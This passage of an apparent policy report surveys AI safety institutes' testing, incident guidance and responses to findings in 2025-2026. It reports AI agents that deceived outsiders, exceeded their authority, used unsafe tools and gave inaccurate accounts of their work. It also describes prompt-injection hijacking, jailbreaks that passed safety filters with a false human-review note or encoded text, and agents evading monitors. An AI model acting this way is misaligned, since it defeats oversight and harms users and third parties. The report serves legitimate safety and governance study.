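Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group contained an accidental risk, such as a request to post several tweets, one of which included a password. To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful request, ignore the hidden instruction or avoid the accidental leak.

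Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B passed 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested models in ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

Some of the failures behind the low pass rates involved no harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. These failures made it hard to predict how safely a more competent agent would act.

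Model A's pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% across languages. With 156 tasks per language, that gap is too large to be due to chance alone. However, translation errors broke some of the tools, and different people reviewed different languages, so the model's safeguards may vary less than its pass rates do. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only for Model A.

The two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, they were stricter than the reviewers. An institute that relied on an AI judge could therefore mistake a difference in judging for a difference in safety. Human reviewers also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's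 data to a doctor without removing the name.

#### Cyber tasks

In the cyber tests, the three institutes gave each model ten attempts at every task and then varied one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference. The choice of task collection had the largest effect, with both models doing much worse on Cybench than on Intercode.

The same model often solved a task in one attempt and failed it in another, as Model F did on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks and Model E did on 39. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, two institutes that each try it once will get different results half the time. In this exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

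The models also reacted differently to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at higher temperatures and that Model F hardly changed. AISI's summary reverses the two models. The full report is more likely to be correct because it also explains that Model F had other settings that limited how random its output could become.

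The models ran into faults in the simulated test computers, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A better model could have worked around these faults, but they may still have lowered the scores.

Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and its later tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens confirmed that it didn't. If members had adopted 2.5 million as a permanent common limit, they would have underestimated the next generation of models.

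### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The US was involved this time, and its standards agency, NIST, also announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and base how hard they push the model on that purpose. They should check their results for faults, state how uncertain they are and consider different languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it and explain the main findings to non-specialists.

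The open questions were more difficult:

- Does every evaluation need a risk model?
- What should evaluators do first when they are short of time and money?
- How much should they publish about dangerous capabilities?
- How flexible should a common report template be?
- How should they test a complete AI system, such as a customer-service product, as opposed to the model inside it?

The lack of agreement on risk models is important because AISI begins its own evaluations with a risk model. Two institutes could follow all eight points and still disagree about whether a high score matters.

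The network completed its first guide to best practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, and covers tests that software can score.

The guide recommends that evaluators score all models the same way but allows them to vary the prompts. A prompt that works well for one model may understate another's ability, so identical prompts can make a comparison less fair. Like AISI, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators tune their prompts on questions not used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result.

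Evaluators should also record which company hosted the model. A host may compress a model to save money, or limit how much text it can handle, so two institutes testing nominally the same model can measure different abilities. The guide advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

The guide leaves out agents, safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave and how to interpret results. Most of the institutes' important findings in 2026 were about agents, which the members have named as a priority for their next guides. Guidance on interpretation may take longer. The founding members had planned to develop shared ways of interpreting tests, but that requires governments to agree on how much danger is acceptable, which is a political decision as well as a scientific one.

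AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers three members published to the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing complete systems in realistic conditions. France advised evaluators with limited resources to ask which decision a test will inform and to begin with quick tests. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous material.

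### The UK and US assessment of Kimi K3

The UK and US institutes have worked together more closely than the network as a whole. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to AISI. That autumn they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by OpenAI's o1, both before deployment.

In July 2026 the institutes assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their first results on 23 July (CAISI, 2026).

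They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight, Chinese) | Leading US models, average |
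|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the US models, but it completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. The Wilson interval for that result is about 2% to 40%, so the model's true success rate is very uncertain. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

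The difference in danger to the public is smaller than the difference in ability. The institutes tested the US models with their safeguards off, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary user could therefore use a larger share of Kimi K3's measured ability than of the US models'.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on it. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more tasks for other models. Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes also did not name the leading US models. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models produced the 76% average.

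This was an easy case for cooperation because Kimi K3 was already public and neither government had to share an unreleased model or reveal a weakness in one of its own country's products.

The UK has made other agreements. On 25 May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Australia's institute to work on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. On 30 June, the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on assessing and managing the risks of advanced AI, which gives AISI a direct link to a country outside the network.

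### Can one test serve many countries?

If institutes trusted one another's methods, a developer might need to submit a model for testing only once. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are the best evidence that this can work, since each evaluation served two governments.

Shared methods could also help developers meet EU requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be sound, to have results that apply outside the test, and to be reproducible by others. NAAIMES recommends practices that support all three, so a well-documented test run elsewhere could be useful evidence for the AI Office, although the network's mission statement does not require the Office to accept it.

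Secrecy makes it harder for one government to rely on another's test. Canada's proposed "selective disclosure" would withhold sensitive material such as cyber tasks, weapons-related questions and details of successful jailbreaks. That would protect the tests, but a government that receives only the score cannot repeat the test or check it for mistakes. Institutes could share the full records privately, though probably only with close allies.

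A test result in one language is weak evidence about a model's safety in another. If Model A's safeguards vary as much as the 2025 exercise suggests, an English test could miss serious problems in other languages. Besides translation, each country needs fluent reviewers who can tell a model's failure from a faulty translation.

Legal definitions differ as well. A hacking test fits the mandates of the UK, the US and the EU, but EU law names loss of control as a risk and the US centre's mandate does not. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* notes that governments often interpret even shared terms, such as "human oversight", according to their own politics.

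Members do not have equal access to models. Some developers told CFG in 2024 that they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. Smaller institutes may therefore depend on what the UK and US decide to share. Even the UK had to wait when the White House asked two companies to let the US government test their models first.

Tests of raw capability are the easiest to share. A model with its safeguards off should be about as able to break into a standard network in London as in Nairobi, and repeating such a test is expensive. How well safeguards work depends more on the local language and the version on sale. One well-equipped institute could therefore test a model's capabilities before release, while others check the public version in their own languages and apply their own legal limits. Developers would face fewer duplicate tests but would still deal with more than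 one government.

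## Guidance for safe development and deployment

A test result covers one model, and few organisations see the full record behind it. The institutes therefore also publish guidance that companies can apply to systems no institute has tested.

Which advice is useful depends on what the reader controls. A developer can retrain a model, protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and decide whether to release it. A deployer, such as a hospital that rents a model over the internet, usually can't do any of this, but it chooses which files and systems the model may access and who checks its work. The hospital has little use for advice on securing weights, but it can use advice on supervising staff who work with AI.

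### How officials write guidance

NIST usually publishes a draft, invites public comment and revises the text. The US centre's guide to measuring uplift reached the comment stage in November 2026.

The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents show how such guidance draws on earlier policy and workshops. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, noted that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended adding AI to existing incident response plans. NIST had told participants that it would use the workshop's results to update its guidelines and write new ones.

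The US centre then drew on its experience running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. Members of a task group in NIST's consortium of outside organisations commented on the text, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. Such consultation brings in people who know where controls fail, but it also lets companies argue for advice they already follow.

The agencies published the practices five months after the workshop, which is quick for NIST. NIST issued its general guide to computer-security incidents in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The new practices build on the 2025 edition.

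Turning guidance into a technical standard takes longer, because the members of a standards body have to agree on exact wording.

### NIST's AI 800 series

NIST publishes guidance and research on testing and managing AI models in its AI 800 series. The first document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), is mainly for developers. It covers the risk that people will deliberately use a model to cause harm, for instance by attacking computers or making a biological weapon.

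AI 800-1 advises developers to work out how someone might misuse a planned model and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. It also advises them to protect the model from theft, measure the risk, release the model only if their safeguards are adequate, and look for and respond to misuse after release.

A developer that followed this advice could produce a description of the threats, the limit it set, its test records and a signed release decision. The dates would show whether it set the limit before it saw the test results.

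*Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) is for anyone who runs tests in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. The draft advises evaluators to choose a benchmark that fits the question they want to answer, record the settings, check the results for faults and claim no more than the scores support. Much of this advice matches the guide that the international network completed in July 2026. The best evidence of compliance would be a report detailed enough for another team to repeat the test and get a similar score.

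NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. It published a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. As of June 2026, NIST had listed no final version of either document.

AI 800-3, a NIST research paper on the statistics of testing, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. Suppose an AI model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator wants to know only how it did on those questions in that run, the score is exactly 80%. If the questions are a random sample of a much larger set, the score on the whole set could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report the same score with very different margins of error.

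*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4) covers the period after release. NIST based it on practitioner workshops and a review of research. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and how it affects society more widely.

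AI 800-4 describes current practice and unsolved problems, so a company cannot really claim to comply with it. A deployer could still use the six subjects as a checklist and show, for each one, what it measures, how often it does so, and who acts on a bad result.

### The October practices on incidents

The agencies wrote the October practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They especially had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. AISI was running such agents in July 2026, when some of them acted against real people.

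The practices define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents, without instruction, take significant actions that breach the task limits or means of oversight set by the operator (the organisation running the agents). A "near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one.

The National Law Review, a legal news service, distinguishes a control incident from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, and the harm need not involve hacking. An agent could cause such an incident by making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission.

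The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed by an adversary. The July agents deceived outsiders without anyone's instruction, so their actions seem to fit the definition.

The case where a fictional target's name matched a real web address is harder to classify. The model attacked a real site, but it was following the test's instructions as written. A company that recorded only control incidents might therefore leave out an accident that affected real people.

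The practices fall into five stages. The last column of the table suggests records that an auditor could ask to see.

| Stage | What the operator should do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1 and 2) | Give agents only the access they need, assess the risks, rehearse a response and start only if senior leaders accept the risk | A dated risk assessment, a signed decision and the results of drills |
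| Detect (3 and 4) | Define what each agent may do, monitor it and test the monitors | Records of attempts to get past the monitors |
| Respond (5 and 6) | Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve evidence | Time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| Recover (7) | Rebuild from verified copies, fix weaknesses and check the controls before restarting | A replay of the incident in which the new controls catch it |
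| Report (8 to 10) | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | Copies of the notices and the dates they went out |

The agencies assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They therefore advise operators to keep monitors and logs out of the agents' reach, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. In an investigation, people should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different model family, because a closely related model might share the original model's faults.

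Even an operator that does all this may miss an incident. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. Some of the most useful techniques may also work less well as AI develops.

The advice on recovery addresses a problem peculiar to AI. If an incident happens during training, the developer's response could itself affect what the model learns. For example, if the developer penalises a model whenever the monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn to obey the rule or to evade the monitor. The agencies advise developers to design a recovery that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

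The duty to preserve evidence can conflict with privacy rules, because an agent's logs may contain personal data that the company should delete. The National Law Review advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident.

#### Where reports go

An operator should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties it only passed through to reach its target. The operator should also file any report the law requires, for example to CISA or the police. After that, the agencies ask the operator to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the US centre and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a description of the damaged computers alone would not help others prevent the same behaviour.

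*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, separates two activities that this route combines. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that all can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event.

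A voluntary reporting system will probably receive too few near-miss reports. A company that reports one admits that its controls almost failed, while a competitor that keeps quiet appears to have had no trouble. If the government later counted the reports, the company that reported most honestly could appear to be the least safe.

### AISI's statement and its 2023 forerunner

On 22 September, the UK Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI. Four days before the American practices appeared, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes how it wants to contribute to that work and which new practices it considers most urgent. AISI argues that recent progress has outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerge earlier, while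 a model is still in development.

AISI also wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The disclaimer may reassure companies that give it access to unreleased models. AISI hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

The same day, the UK's AI minister, Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If Parliament passes them, some of what the American agencies recommend could become a legal duty in the UK.

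The British had published a longer list of practices three years earlier. UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) appeared just before the Bletchley summit and described nine:

- responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous;
- evaluations and red teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker;
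- sharing information about models with governments, users and others;
- security controls, including protection of the weights;
- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
- labels or other identifiers for AI-generated material;
- research on the risks of AI;
- prevention and monitoring of misuse;
- checks on the data used for training.

The government offered these as a "potential menu" for a very small number of leading companies and did not recommend any particular combination. It expected to revise the list regularly.

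Its most precise advice was about thresholds. A developer should describe each threshold using specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. The developer should also set an earlier warning level, so that the model would not pass the dangerous one before safeguards were ready. If the agreed safeguards were missing, the developer should be prepared to pause.

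The 2023 paper covered the harm a model could cause before release, through theft, a leak or use inside the company, but none of its nine headings was about agents that act outside their instructions. The 2026 documents respond to actual incidents and are more specific about how to contain and monitor an agent.

### Advice for organisations that use AI

Japan's AI Safety Institute argued in slides for NIST's May workshop that real users, data and tools partly shape an AI system's behaviour once it is in operation. The institute therefore wants organisations to evaluate how ready they are for an incident as well as how the system performs.

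Japan AISI bases its incident response framework on the assumption that incidents are inevitable. It judges a system by whether staff can see what the system is doing (observability) and contain it (controllability). Without these, an organisation may not know how far a fault has spread and may have to shut down much more than necessary.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework came nine months before the American practices, which The National Law Review wrongly called the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents. Agencies from several countries also issued joint advice on adopting AI agents in May 2026.

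In October 2025, Australia's National AI Centre published *Guidance for AI Adoption* for a broader audience of organisations that use any kind of AI. It has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand the impacts, manage the risks, share essential information, test and monitor the system, and keep people in control. A small business could follow these without technical staff, but it would need more detailed advice before letting an AI agent act on its behalf.

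### An example: a hospital booking agent

Suppose an English hospital trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals, wants an agent to read patients' records and book their appointments. The trust buys the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's model, so the trust is a deployer.

#### Risk assessment

The trust first lists what could go wrong and who could be harmed. The agent might open the wrong patient's record, book a routine slot for someone who needs urgent care, or cancel an appointment by mistake. A referral letter could also contain a hidden instruction to send records to an outsider.

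If the agent obeyed that hidden instruction, the October definition would not count it as a control incident, because an attacker had directed the agent. The patient would lose just as much privacy, so the trust needs to prepare for this case too. The trust also decides which errors it can tolerate and names a senior manager who must accept the remaining risk.

#### Permissions

The agent gets its own account, separate from any employee's. It can read only the parts of a record that it needs to arrange the appointment, and it can change only the booking system, not diagnoses or prescriptions. It can send messages only through the trust's approved system.

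Saul (2026), who manages an incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends four preparations for an incident. The trust would list every account and access key the agent uses, trace where its data goes, describe how it might fail and plan how to isolate it. For example, the trust needs to know whether switching off the agent would also stop the software nurses use to see the day's appointments.

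#### Testing

The trust first tests the agent on invented patients in a copy of the booking system. The test cases include patients who share a name, patients who need an interpreter, contradictory letters and letters with hidden instructions. Staff compare the agent's bookings with those of experienced clerks, whose error rate is the baseline.

If the agent makes no wrong-patient errors in 300 independent test bookings, its true error rate could still be about 1%, since the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. At 1,000 bookings a day, that would mean about ten wrong-patient errors a day. After 3,000 test bookings without an error, the upper limit would fall to about one a day. Both figures apply only if the test cases resemble the hospital's real work.

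#### Human approval

At first, a clerk approves every booking. If the results are good, the trust can let the agent move routine appointments on its own but keep human approval for urgent referrals and cancellations.

Approval works only if the clerk has time to check each booking. A clerk who has to approve hundreds of correct bookings a day may begin to accept them without reading. The trust can test for this by occasionally inserting a wrong booking and seeing whether the clerk notices. A safety check then removes any the clerk misses, so no patient is affected.

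#### Monitoring

The trust records which files the agent opens, what it changes and which bookings staff correct. It can also use a "canary", one of the detection methods in the October practices. Here, that is a fictional patient record that no booking would require the agent to open. If the agent opens it, the trust knows the agent has gone outside its task.

Complaints are another source of evidence. A patient with the wrong appointment may notice the mistake before software detects it, so reception staff need a simple way to report it.

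The contract should require the supplier to tell the trust before it changes the underlying model. The trust then repeats its tests, because a newer model could be better at booking appointments but worse at handling hidden instructions. The supplier should also have to report incidents at other customers, which the trust could not otherwise know about.

#### Withdrawal

If the agent opens the canary record, the trust stops the agent, cancels its access and moves booking back to the clerks, who need enough practice to do the job without it. Staff preserve the logs and find out which patients the agent has dealt with since it was last verified to be behaving well. They might have to check only 200 bookings if the logs are good, but every booking since the agent started work if they are not.

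The trust tells the supplier and affected patients, and makes any report that data protection law requires. It restarts the agent only after it has found the cause and replayed the incident to confirm that the new controls would prevent a repeat. If staff spend more time correcting the agent than they used to spend on bookings, the trust should withdraw it permanently, even if nothing dangerous has happened.

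### Do companies follow voluntary guidance?

Critics can object that guidance such as the 2023 British list is too general to change what companies do. Each company could choose which items to adopt and set its own thresholds, so two companies could both claim to follow the list while accepting very different levels of risk.

The October practices are harder to satisfy with a vague policy, because an auditor can check whether an operator tested its monitors or replayed an incident. The agencies still leave important judgements to the operator, including how much risk its leaders may accept. A fixed limit on risk that suited one agent might be wrong for another.

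Evidence on uptake comes mostly from published safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs at the UK government's request before the Bletchley summit (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only twelve companies had a published policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty had not kept their promise.

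The policies do share features with the guidance. METR found in August 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, as the UK had suggested. The UK's advice may have helped spread this practice to companies that lacked it, but the overlap does not show that it did, because the government had drawn its list partly from what leading companies were already doing.

A published policy is weak evidence of what happens inside a company. To learn whether a developer follows its policy, an outsider would need to see its test records and release decisions, and perhaps speak to its staff. The UK government says that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies decide how to deploy their models. This claim is plausible because AISI works directly with developers, but the government has an interest in presenting its institute as effective.

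It is too early to measure uptake of the October practices. Deployers are also harder to study than developers because there are so many of them and few publish a safety policy.

Companies may have more reason to follow guidance if ignoring it could cost them money. The National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed or deployed its AI reasonably. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could ask why the company had skipped a precaution that three government agencies recommended. The company could still argue that the precaution did not suit its system, but saying it had never considered the precaution would not be a good enough answer.

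Breaking a public promise may create another risk for a company. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September, and Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to act against a signatory that failed to keep its word. A company that falsely advertised compliance with the October practices might face similar action, but one that never mentioned them would not.

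Large customers can ask suppliers for more than the law requires. According to NIST, the US centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement for a government platform called USAi. A hospital trust has less buying power, but several trusts could agree to buy only from suppliers that provide test records and report incidents. Suppliers that wanted their business would then have to follow that part of the guidance.

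## What happens after a finding

An institute without legal powers can report a problem, but someone else has to decide what to do about it. The best-documented response is that developers fix their own safeguards.

### Repairs to safeguards

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

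CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI had seen an early version of the product but attacked the released one, so the public was probably exposed until the fix.

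AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. More than a dozen detailed reports from AISI led to product fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training of its filters.

Both institutes also attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that attackers could get a request past an early version by adding a false note that human review had taken place. Anthropic patched this weakness. Another attack encoded harmful conversations so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

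Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the two companies' posts for the results, and NIST cites the same posts as proof of "concrete security improvements". The posts are credible because the companies admit specific, embarrassing flaws and both governments endorsed the accounts. But the posts do not provide an independent measure of how much harder misuse became.

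OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the testing, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished, though it had switched off account bans for AISI's tests.

Fixes also need to be retested. After AISI evaluated GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, OpenAI updated the model's safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

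### Delayed and restricted releases

The clearest delays of 2026 followed developers' own tests. In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because its internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company released the model in September but gave the strongest cyber features only to a small group of trusted testers. A week after OpenAI announced its delay, the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

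OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work. Jain also said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off. In this case, OpenAI wanted a model that would persist with difficult tasks, but persistence can lead a model to exceed its instructions.

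On the same day, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. The two findings are similar, but AISI's finding was about the previous model. AISI may have influenced OpenAI by sharing its results earlier, though there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and made the decision.

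### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government made the decision on Claude Fable 5 after a warning from another company. Fable 5 was Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5, which was more capable at cyber work. In June 2026, days after the launch, researchers at Amazon got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site.

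Amazon warned the government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for this purpose.

Anthropic argued that less powerful models had the same weakness, and a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts agreed, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. Anthropic still trained a new filter to block the technique. The company said the filter worked 99.9% of the time but would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

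Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, first allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The suspension therefore lasted 18 days, or 19 if counted until users regained access.

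CAISI tested the safeguards but did not decide the outcome. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the ban. However, they may have formed that opinion only after the order, and a strong system can still have a serious gap.

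Lutnick's explanation also went beyond a test result. Bove (2026) reports that he wrote of working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models.

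### Warnings to users

An institute's finding can lead to a public warning, as it did in December 2026, when the NCSC issued advice after AISI's Zero Energy test. The NCSC advised organisations to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, update or monitor them properly. It also recommended passkeys (a replacement for passwords), tested backups and practice in keeping critical services running while staff isolate a compromised system, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each organisation decides whether to follow the advice, and it is not known how many did.

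### Information for buyers

CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) could bring test results into government purchasing. The two agencies signed it in March 2026 to support the USAi platform. CAISI is to help develop ways to test performance, security and usefulness in agencies' daily work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

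NIST mentioned no power for CAISI to exclude a product, and there is no documented case of an agency rejecting one because of this agreement. GSA said the aim was to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, so excluding products is not the agreement's main purpose. A buyer could still reject a product because of a poor result.

CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, shows why buyers might want their own evidence. By the developer's figures, the model performed roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old in April 2026. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old.

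CAISI reached this estimate by treating models like students and test tasks like exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving it is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

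The developer's results may have been accurate. CAISI reproduced the developer's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the model nearly matched Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results. The developer's choice of tests could have misled a buyer who needed to rewrite software.

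The Chinese model might still have an advantage on price. It cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests that CAISI compared.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It was harder to hijack than the other open-weight models CAISI tested. A buyer would need to consider both results. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards.

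Other testers partly support these findings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. AISI separately found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. However, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's tests included building attacks, which may explain the difference.

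### Regulators' cases

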